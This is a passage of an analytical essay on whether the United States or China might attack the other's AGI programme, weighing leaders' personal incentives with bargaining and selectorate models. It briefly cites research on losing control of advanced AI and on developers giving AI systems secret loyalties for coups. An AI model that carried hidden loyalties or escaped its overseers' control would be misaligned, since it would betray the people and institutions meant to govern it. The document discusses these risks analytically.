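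An invasion of Taiwan would be a poor way to gain popularity, because a leader who tried and failed would probably be worse off than one who never tried. This reasoning assumes that someone could punish Xi for failing. In *The Personalist Republic of China*, Rixin Wen argues that loyalty to Xi now outweighs the party's norms on retirement and collective decisions. Xi has also removed many of the officers best placed to act against him. The party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, in October 2025, and the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, in January 2026.

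Outsiders disagree about whether these purges come from fear or confidence. If Xi believed the generals were plotting, he would have reason to keep the army close to home until he trusted its new commanders. If he removed them because nobody could stop him, he has less to fear from a failed war than Jiang did in 1996. In either case, the army has lost some of its most experienced officers, and their replacements, having seen what can happen to a general who displeases Xi, may be reluctant to tell him that an invasion would fail.

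## Is a preventive attack on a rival's AGI programme plausible in the first place?

China has mostly used force in response to a rival's gains in a single dispute, such as India's new posts on the Himalayan border. If the United States built AGI first, China might expect to grow weaker in every dispute at once, and the United States would have the same worry if China built it first. Most analysts who ask whether this could lead to an attack treat each country as a single actor with one national interest, as in the bargaining model.

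AGI would be at least as capable as humans, and superintelligence would be far more capable than any human. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and China has less computing power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters now expect this much sooner.

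### Why AGI resembles a sudden shift in power

In the bargaining model, a deal breaks down when power is about to shift by more than the two sides would save by avoiding war. Economies and armies usually grow too slowly for that. AGI could change the balance faster, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that this could turn a small lead into a much larger one. The leading country could also run many copies of its system at once and put them to work on weapons. A commentary from LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, gives the example of millions of combat drones, each flown by an AI as skilled as a champion fighter pilot.

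Some writers believe that the country leading in AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way on every issue indefinitely. It could promise to be moderate, but nobody could enforce the promise. Patell and Guest call the worst case, in which the leading country threatens another country's survival, "trampling".

A rival's AGI could be dangerous even if the rival meant no harm, because the rival might lose control of it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, lists this among five ways AGI could affect the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues think such a loss of control could endanger human survival. A country that feared this would have a reason to attack even if its rival promised good behaviour, but the two countries would also share an interest in developing AGI slowly.

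### What an attacker would need to know

A nuclear test is a single event, but Stokes warns that the emergence of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable". A government might act too late if it waited for proof, or attack a programme that was about to fail if it acted on early signs.

Satellite pictures can show roughly how large a data centre is, but not how capable its AI is. Rendall and colleagues note that even direct tests of AI systems are often inaccurate, so two governments could disagree about which is stronger. Private information, Fearon's other cause of war, would then add to the commitment problem.

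In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI would be the main danger, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees because racing encourages companies and governments to neglect safety.

Even a correct report that a rival had AGI wouldn't show how much stronger the rival had become. As Stokes points out, a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost, and it might fail.

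An attack might also have only a brief effect. A trained model is a set of files that its owners can copy to another site, and surviving engineers would keep their knowledge. Bombing would destroy chips, which take longer to replace, so it might delay China more than the United States. When the two countries are only a few months apart, a short delay could matter, but only if the attacker used it to get ahead and stay ahead.

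### Theft, sabotage, strikes and war

A government worried about a rival's AGI has options short of war. One is to steal the technology. Theft gives the government a copy without stopping the rival, so it suits a government that would accept equality with its rival. Governments already spy on each other constantly, and theft is the option least likely to start a war.

Cyber sabotage could shut down a data centre or ruin a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. The victim might not know who was responsible, or might mistake the damage for an ordinary fault. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that this weakens deterrence, since a country can't credibly threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify.

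A missile strike on a data centre would be much harder to disguise. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but neither country has nuclear weapons, and Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel. An American strike on a data centre in mainland China would be an open attack on a nuclear power in peacetime, and China might respond by striking American bases or data centres. Either side could then decide that it had to hit the other's missiles and air defences too, which would mean general war.

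Stokes's report discusses several of these options. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that conventional bombs could destroy data centres. The headline is more dramatic than the report's recommendation that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Such an exercise could just as easily persuade officials that a strike would fail. CNAS also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI if China gets it first, monitoring the resources that go into AGI, and opening diplomatic channels on AI.

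### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that sabotage could prevent a race for dominance. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, through anything from secretly degrading a training run to bombing data centres. They argued that the leading AI powers are already in this position because sabotage is fairly easy.

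*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at RAND, an American research organisation, disputes this. It argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. The threat of an attack could also encourage a country to hurry, because it might be able to block the attack if it reached superintelligence in time.

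The objection about the number of targets is strongest against bombing, because a saboteur inside one important project might do serious damage without attacking the others. The other objections apply to secret sabotage too, because a saboteur still has to know which project matters and when to act.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines whether China would behave as the theory requires. China has good reason to watch American AI closely, and American projects probably can't keep its spies out. But influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might see everything American companies were doing and still not recognise the danger in time to stop them.

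Root (2026) suggests another reason rivals might hold back. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root models the race to AGI as a series of games and works out the players' most likely actions in each. The last game adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, which could create conditions for cooperation to stop AGI from spreading.

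### How likely is an attack?

Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is. Burdette and Demelash (2025) are at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they judge war unlikely in absolute terms, based on a framework of variables and three scenarios rather than measured frequencies.

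Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, the losses it would bring, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The table uses invented numbers to show how much depends on leaders' beliefs about these variables. It treats nuclear war as three times as bad as domination by the rival and leaves out other losses.

| | Doubtful leaders | Convinced leaders |
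|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival's AGI would bring a decisive advantage | 40% | 100% |
| Chance that the rival would use it to dominate them | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that an attack would prevent this | 30% | 90% |
| Highest risk of nuclear war worth accepting | 2% | 30% |

For the doubtful leaders, an attack lowers the chance of domination by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06. Dividing by three gives the most risk they would accept, 2%, and any sensible estimate of the risk from bombing China would probably be higher. The convinced leaders would accept 15 times as much risk, even if the technology were the same. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because convincing leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful could make an attack more likely. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaders would have less reason to panic, since the country behind would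 have time to catch up.

In the bargaining model, the high cost of nuclear war can remove a declining state's reason to attack. War cost each state only 0.05 in the earlier example with five pies. If it cost each state 1.5 instead, the declining state, with its even chance of winning, would expect 0.5 × 5 − 1.5 = 1 from fighting. Its rival could match that by giving it the whole first pie, even if the declining state had no chance of winning a later war. Nuclear war would cost far more than 1.5. An attack could still make sense to a state that expected trampling, which is worse than getting none of the later pies, or to one that thought it could attack without starting a nuclear war.

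Fearon, who developed this bargaining model, doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power trample another. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI couldn't reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or provide a perfect defence against them. The attacker could never test such a complicated operation in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, random movements and other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, even a country that AGI had made much richer couldn't safely invade a nuclear rival. But a blog post, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a country could break free of nuclear deterrence two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. A lead of a few months would be too short unless it grew.

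But leaders may not share Fearon's view. Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, so a government could attack to prevent a disarming strike even if such a strike was never technically possible.

### Preventing a monopoly or keeping one

Burdette and Demelash also conclude that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The RAND version of their work, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison about preventive "attacks", which need not become wars.

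Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that a country with AGI is likelier to attack a rival's programme than a country without it makes sense if AGI is useful in war. A country that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might have better cyber weapons and better protection from retaliation. A country trying to stop its rival from getting AGI first would have to guess at the danger and attack while the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. But the country with AGI might also have less to fear, because a second country getting it might only restore the balance, which is less frightening than a rival's monopoly. If the United States reached AGI first, their conclusion would make it likelier to attack than China.

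The closest historical case gives little support to the idea that a country would attack a rival's AGI programme to keep its lead. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep it. But it had few bombs for much of that time, and American intelligence didn't expect a Soviet test so soon. A country with AGI might have better weapons and better information.

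### Can the leading country reassure its rival?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use AI to threaten their survival. Such a promise would have to hold after the United States had become much stronger, when breaking it could bring enormous gains and other countries could do little in response. The officials who made the promise might also leave office, or change their minds once dominance was within reach.

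Patell and Guest suggest, among other measures, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for a model's behaviour. They think it would be very hard to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain overwhelming new capabilities, but rivals will probably be less certain. If China saw an even chance that a decisive advantage was possible, an even chance that the United States would then get one, and an even chance that the United States would use that advantage to trample China, the combined risk would be one in eight. Halving the last chance would cut the combined risk to one in sixteen, which might make an attack unattractive.

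A government can also make an attack on its own programme less likely to succeed. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading work across several well-protected data centres so that no single site is essential. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on withstanding whatever the AGI race brings rather than on winning it or slowing it down. Their plan includes more resilient AI infrastructure and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. A country that could survive its rival's AGI would have less reason to attack the rival's programme.

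Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Such a channel could correct a mistaken belief, as the American diplomat in Warsaw did in 1962 when China feared an invasion from Taiwan, but it wouldn't make a promise binding. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think traditional arms control is a poor fit for AI. Military and civilian systems are so similar that inspectors would need access to both countries' military and commercial secrets.

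China may also be pursuing AGI less intensely than talk of a race implies, which would leave the United States with less to prevent. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn against provoking it to start. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but is less central to AI work in China than in Silicon Valley. Public preparations for an attack could persuade Chinese leaders that AGI was worth racing for.

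### One decision-maker or many?

The assumption that each country is a single actor is clearest in the formal models. Root treats the race as a game between players who choose strategies. In a separate model from RAND, the choice is whether to accelerate AGI development, given the benefits of being first and the dangers of moving fast. Burdette and Demelash often refer to leaders' beliefs, but these are beliefs about the danger to their country, and none of the four variables concerns a leader's own hold on office.

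Other works discuss domestic actors in more detail. Stokes describes Chinese policy on AGI as a messy mixture of approaches, and IAPS considers which ideas influential people in China find convincing. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel in which companies as well as governments would enforce standards for military AI.

Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as an extension of American state power. China might therefore hold the American government responsible for a company's AGI even if the government had little control over it. Patell and Guest also doubt that a president's public promise of restraint would reassure China much, because American voters might not punish a president who broke it to the country's advantage.

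## What would American and Chinese leaders themselves stand to lose or gain by attacking?

An American president who ordered an attack on a Chinese AGI project, or a Chinese leader who ordered one on an American project, would also have to consider the personal consequences. If the attack failed, the president might lose the support of voters and Congress, while the Chinese leader might lose power to his colleagues and end up in prison. Selectorate theory and its rivals weren't about AGI, so applying them to it takes some guesswork, for example about how much a failed strike would hurt the leader who ordered it.

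### Trump's last term

The 22nd Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so Donald Trump's presidency should end in January 2029. He still hints at running again, but Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked, while calling law ‘very strong’* (2026) reports that he accepts that the law against it is strong.

Trump can't win another term through a successful attack or lose one through a failed attack. In *War and the Reelection Motive* (2014), Sean Zeigler, Jan Pierskalla and Sandip Mazumder studied 48 democracies with term limits and found that leaders in their final terms were more likely to start conflicts than leaders who could run again. This suggests that elections discourage leaders from starting wars more often than they encourage it. Other research on timing is mixed. Valenzuela Correa and Smith cite one finding that American presidents are more likely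 to use force in presidential election years, and another that American involvement in crises declines the longer a president serves.

A leader who will soon retire also has less to gain from preventing a long decline. In the earlier example with five pies, the declining side attacked because it would get so little of the later ones. A leader who expected to leave after two periods, and cared only about those, would get 0.5 × 2 − 0.05 = 0.95 from war. Peace could bring the whole first pie and about 0.19 of the second, or about 1.19 in total, so this leader would accept the deal. A leader who expected to stay for three periods would choose war, because it would bring 1.45 and peace only about 1.38. By this logic, Trump has less reason than Xi to fight over a decline that would come mostly after 2029. But AGI could arrive before then, and presidents usually care about their party and their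 place in history.

Voters can still punish a president's party. On 3 November 2026, eight months after the attack on Iran, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026), they took seven Senate seats from Republicans, giving them at least 54, and won about 255 House seats. Mesa lists the war and high prices among the causes, and reports that Trump's approval had fallen to 31% in one poll.

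Much of the damage may have come from higher fuel prices. Mesa cites a Pew survey in which the share of Americans who were very concerned about gas and energy prices rose from 43% in January to 74% in October. It's hard to say how many votes Republicans lost because of the war itself, because presidents' parties usually lose House seats in midterms, and PBS News' *Trump says Democrats 'did a good job,' blames Republican candidates* (2026) also mentions Trump's tariffs. But the result fits selectorate theory's claim that a costly war hurts a leader with a large coalition politically. A war with China would interrupt far more trade than the war with Iran did. Still, Trump attacked Iran in an election year, so the approaching midterms evidently didn't deter him.

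Congress could also try to remove him. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate in Midterm Rebuke to Trump* (2026) cites a TIME report that Adam Smith, the Democrat expected to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants to impeach Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. The House can impeach with a simple majority, but conviction takes 67 senators if all 100 vote, so 13 Republicans would have to join the 54 Democrats. That looks unlikely over Iran, but a failed strike on a nuclear power might persuade some of them.

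### Xi before the 2027 congress

Xi has led China since 2012 and will be 74 when the Communist Party holds its next congress, in the autumn of 2027. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) reports that specialists expect him to stay on for a fourth term, which would normally last until 2032, and that he has no obvious successor. Researchers at the Asia Society Policy Institute think that naming an heir would give power to a subordinate he couldn't fully control, but that putting off the choice leaves nobody ready to take over.

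Xi has also removed many of the people who might have limited his power. The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022 and now has two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin. Infobae cites a South China Morning Post count of 35 full members of the Central Committee who have come under investigation or lost their seats in the legislature. That is about one in six of the 205 people who formally elect the party leader.

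In the life-cycle model, such purges strengthen a leader because the remaining supporters can be surer of their places. These expulsions may not have that effect, because one of the generals, Zhang Youxia, was a close ally of Xi, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). If Zhang wasn't safe after so many years, other supporters have reason to worry.

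The earlier example shows how much this could matter. An autocrat with a coalition of 5% of the selectorate had an advantage of 1.78 over a challenger after ten periods, when supporters had a 0.99 chance of keeping their places. If supporters put that chance at only five in six, the advantage falls to about 1.13. Xi would still be safer than a new leader, but less safe than his years in office imply. Similarly, researchers at Brookings think Xi can replace the men he has purged but can't regain the trust he has lost, and that he may become more isolated.

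Senior officials who fall from power in China can expect harsh treatment. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports that investigators accused the two generals of forming cliques, being disloyal to the party and taking huge bribes, and that their cases would go to military prosecutors. In May 2026 two former defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, received death sentences for corruption, according to Confirmado's *La Justicia de China condena a muerte a dos exministros de Defensa* (2026).

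Death sentences in Chinese corruption cases often don't end in execution. Xinhua's *Ex-government chief of south China's Guangxi sentenced to death with reprieve* (2026) reports that Lan Tianli, who took bribes worth about $87.5 million, received a death sentence that will become life imprisonment without parole after two years.

All these men were subordinates, and China's top leaders have fared better. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao retired at the end of their terms, and even Zhao Ziyang suffered nothing worse than house arrest. Xi might expect worse treatment than Zhao received, because any coalition that removed him would probably include friends and relatives of people he had jailed. He therefore probably has a lot to lose personally if he is removed.

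### Which way each mechanism pushes

The table's entries are inferences from the models and the two leaders' circumstances. They cover an open attack, such as a missile strike on data centres.

| Mechanism | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition size | Against attacking unless success looks nearly certain | Little restraint, because core supporters would probably stay loyal after a failure |
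| Time in office | Little effect on security, but the final term weakens the fear of voters | Towards attacking if long rule has made Xi safe, less so if the purges have unsettled his supporters |
| Effect of defeat | Little effect, on the average evidence | Against attacking if failure is likely, towards it if success is likely |
| Post-exit fate | Little effect unless the president fears prosecution | Magnifies whichever way Xi's chance of survival points |
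| Coups | No effect | Against a large war while the high command is depleted |
| Blame for inaction | Towards doing something, though usually something cheaper than an attack | Weak unless the elite comes to see American AGI as a threat to the party |

The entry on coups in Beijing could be wrong, since fear of his officers might give Xi a reason to keep them busy abroad. But a missile strike would send few officers abroad, and a long war would require Xi to give real authority to commanders he had just appointed. The Rocket Force, which would fire the missiles, lost its commander in the 2023 purge.

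Some of these gains and losses also matter more than others. American presidents have long been blamed for inaction, from the loss of China to the missile gap, but they usually responded by spending money rather than by attacking.

### High stakes can favour peace or war

The table can't be added up row by row because of Debs and Goemans's two quantities, the effect of an outcome on a leader's survival and the stakes of losing office. Suppose an attack on a rival's AGI project has an even chance of success, and the leader who orders it loses 0.05 whether or not it succeeds. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the country's gains and losses.

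| | Survival after success | Survival after failure | Average if he attacks | Survival if he waits | Private stakes | Change in survival × stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Autocrat under pressure | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.70 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Secure autocrat | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.85 | 10 | −0.75 |

For a president who can't run again, the survival figures could represent the chance that his party keeps the White House. Attacking improves that chance slightly, but the gain of 0.025 is smaller than the loss of 0.05 from attacking, so he waits. The autocrat under pressure would gain 0.75 by attacking, so he attacks. The secure autocrat has the same stakes and the same prospects after an attack, but he is safer if he waits. He would lose 0.75 by attacking, so he doesn't.

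High stakes multiply whatever difference an attack makes to a leader's survival, whether good or bad, so a frightened ruler could be either the most dangerous or the most cautious leader in a crisis. The president would attack too if his stakes were 10, since his gain would rise to 0.25. A president might have stakes like that if he expected to go to prison after his party lost power. Trump faced four criminal indictments after his first term. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that presidents have broad immunity for official acts, which would probably cover ordering a strike.

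With the numbers in the table, the president attacks if the chance of success is above about 67%, the autocrat under pressure if it is above 30%, and the secure autocrat only if it is above about 73%. Xi now looks more like the secure autocrat, because he seems likely to get another term if nothing goes wrong. He would look more like the autocrat under pressure if his colleagues came to believe that waiting for American AGI would ruin them all.

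The president's figures may overstate the benefit of attacking. Nobody could show what China would have built without the strike, so voters might not be able to tell that it had worked. If success raised the president's chance of staying in office only to 0.46, an attack would lower his average chance to 0.43, and he would do better to wait even if the attack had no other drawbacks.

### Who is more afraid of failing?

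Selectorate theory and the Debs-Goemans model differ on which leader a likely failure would deter more. In the earlier selectorate example, a defeat removed the leader with a coalition of 50 but not the leader with a coalition of 5. If an attack had only a 10% chance of success, the first leader would lose office nine times in ten and the second would never lose it. On those numbers, the president should be much more afraid of failing than the general secretary.

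Debs and Goemans's estimates imply the opposite. In the earlier illustration based on them, an autocrat had a 73% chance of still being in office after three years of peace. Attacking with a 10% chance of victory would cut that to about 51%. The elected leader's chance was 42% whatever happened, so attacking would not reduce it. An autocrat is also more likely to face prison or death after losing power, so the 22-point drop would matter more to him.

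The disagreement about Xi is over whether anyone could remove him, which is what mattered for culpable autocrats in Croco and Weeks's study. Xi would certainly be culpable if China attacked. The empty seats on the military commission suggest that few people could organise against him, which supports selectorate theory's prediction.

But the Asia Society researchers warn that Xi, though dominant, is not all-powerful, since he has to control a party of about 100 million members. In a speech published in October 2026, he complained that officials proclaim their loyalty and then act on their own. This is weak evidence that he is vulnerable, because officials who ignore orders aren't necessarily able to depose a leader.

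The disagreement about the president depends partly on whether elected leaders choose their wars so carefully that it's hard to see how severely voters punish defeat. Trump's term limit weakens the threat of punishment, whatever voters want. So neither man may have much to fear at home from a failed attack. Selectorate theory would be right that Xi's supporters would stay loyal, and Debs and Goemans would be right that defeat hardly changes the president's prospects. Any restraint would then have to come from concern for the country or fear of the other side's weapons.

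The two theories disagree only about a limited failure, such as a strike that missed the important servers and led both sides to back away after a few days. If a failed attack led to nuclear war, the leaders could lose their capitals and their lives, and even a loyal coalition couldn't protect them. Debs and Goemans's estimates come mostly from wars between countries that couldn't fight a nuclear war with each other, so they probably understate how much any leader would fear attacking a nuclear power.

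### Does Beijing see American AGI as a threat to party rule?

A Chinese leader would have a strong personal reason to attack if he thought American AGI would bring down the Communist Party. Patell and Guest mention cyberattacks and extremely well-designed influence operations among the threats that powerful AI might let the United States pose to other countries. The party might fear the influence operations most, because they could turn Chinese citizens or officials against it without an invasion.

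CNAS lists control over the global information environment as one way AGI could shift power between the two countries. It also recommends that the United States limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer other countries AGI compatible with democracy. Americans may see this as competition for customers and allies, but Chinese officials could easily read it as a plan to weaken one-party rule.

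Neither work shows that Xi thinks this way. Patell and Guest are writing about American adversaries in general, and Chinese leaders' public statements suggest more ordinary worries. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he proposed laws, technical monitoring and emergency plans to deal with the risks. Chinese rules from 2023 forbid generative AI services to produce content that incites people to subvert state power. The party worries about what AI might tell its citizens, but it can block a foreign chatbot much more easily than it can destroy an American data centre.

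If the party came to see American AGI as a mortal threat, Xi's interests and those of his supporters would largely coincide. He could openly explain that he wanted war to preserve party rule, because the generals and provincial leaders would have as much to lose as he did. They might even blame him for waiting. If he feared only a plot by colleagues, he would have to hide his motive from them. Patell and Guest add that a rival might expect an American advantage to be temporary, in which case the party could try to hold out until China caught up.

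### Sabotage in secret

If voters never hear about a covert sabotage operation, they can't reward the president for its success or punish the president for its failure.

Suppose the president in the example tries sabotage instead of an open attack, again with an even chance of success. If it works, China falls behind and nobody has reason to accuse him of losing the race, so his chance of survival rises from 0.45 to 0.48. If it fails, it stays secret four times in five and leaves his chance at 0.45, but a leak cuts it to 0.40. His average chance of survival is therefore 0.46, a gain of only 0.01, but an open attack would leave him 0.025 worse off once its harm to him is counted. If the sabotage operation itself does him almost no personal harm, it is his best choice.

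Leaders can also reveal a secret operation after it succeeds. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. In June 2012, five months before the presidential election, the New York Times described Barack Obama's role in the operation. Republicans such as Senator John McCain accused the White House of leaking the story to make the president look strong, which Obama denied.

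Some insiders would know even about a covert attack. American law requires the president to tell congressional leaders about covert action, and even in exceptional cases he must tell eight of them, four from the other party. This could protect him if the operation went wrong. Opposition leaders who had known about it and not objected would find it harder to criticize him afterwards, just as parties that vote for a war find it harder to benefit politically from a defeat.

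Keeping an operation secret changes what Xi stands to gain or lose less than it does for an American president, because the people who could remove Xi are few enough to brief in person. He could take credit for a success with the Politburo without telling the public, but he might not be able to hide a failure from its members. Sabotage would still appeal to him as a way of avoiding war with the United States.

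Secrecy can also help the victim's leader avoid a war. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones during the Korean War, and American officials knew but kept quiet. Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that they did so because the news would have created pressure to widen the war. A president who discovered Chinese sabotage at an American AI company might also keep it secret. But the company's staff and investors would have to keep quiet too, and a president caught hiding the attack would look weak and dishonest.

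### What if AI makes supporters less necessary?

The analysis so far has held the size of each leader's winning coalition, W, fixed. But leaders need supporters partly because they need people to fight, collect taxes and carry out orders, and AI might be able to do much of that work. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that replacing people with AI in this way could let a very small group seize power. Anyone attempting a coup has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems that replaced them might obey whoever controlled the systems.

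*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower process that needs no coup. Governments look after citizens partly because they need their labour, taxes and military service. If AI supplied all three, governments would have less reason to respond to what citizens wanted. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares such governments to rulers who live on oil revenue.

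A government that needs fewer workers may still need just as many supporters. As long as the United States holds free elections, a president needs tens of millions of votes, even if machines do all the government's work. Norway remains a democracy despite earning a great deal from oil. AI would shrink the American coalition only if leaders used it to get around the rules, for instance by ignoring an election result and relying on machines that would carry out their orders. In China, where informal power matters more than votes, the coalition could shrink without any formal break with the rules.

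If the winning coalition (W) did shrink, selectorate theory predicts that leaders would be safer in office, choose their wars less carefully and put less effort into winning them. A president with few supporters to please would no longer need to be nearly certain of success before attacking. In the life-cycle example, shrinking the coalition from 5% of the selectorate to 1% would raise a long-serving leader's advantage over a challenger from 1.78 to about 4.3, and the share of the budget spent on a dispute would fall from 4% to 1%.

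The prediction about effort is the weaker of the two because it depends on money being scarce. If AI made a country much richer and machines did the fighting, a ruler might be able to pay his few supporters lavishly and still fight hard. Fewer soldiers would also die, so even a leader who depended on voters might find it easier to win public support for a war.

Oil states offer some evidence about how rulers behave when they don't need to tax their citizens. Jeff Colgan's *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (2010) found that oil states got into militarised disputes over 50% more often than other states. The danger came mainly from those with revolutionary leaders, such as Muammar Qaddafi, while many other oil exporters were peaceful. Freedom from domestic pressure seems to let leaders act on the aims they already have, so much would depend on who was in charge when AI removed that pressure.

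The transition could be dangerous even if the end result was stable. A leader might promise his soldiers and officials that they would keep their rewards after machines could do their jobs, but nothing would force him to honor that promise. They would therefore have reason to remove him while he still needed them. The same commitment problem can lead to preventive war between countries.

If a democracy's leader came to need the support of fewer people, the leader's coalition would also pass through the medium sizes at which, according to *Coups*, its members are worst off and most likely to rebel. The danger of a coup could then push the leader either towards a foreign dispute or away from one.

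AI soldiers could eventually let rulers build a strong army without fearing a coup. A ruler who trusted his machines wouldn't need to divide them into rival forces or promote bad commanders for their loyalty. A divided army seems to keep some rulers out of foreign disputes, so this change could make them less cautious. But Davidson and colleagues warn that developers could give an AI system secret loyalties, so a ruler might come to fear a coup by his engineers.

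If a ruler solved that problem too, and nobody at home could remove him, the outcome of a war would affect his hold on power only if a foreign enemy overthrew him. He would have good reason to fear a rival's AGI, and no general or voter could stop him from attacking it. But he would also know that he was most likely to fall by losing a war to that rival.
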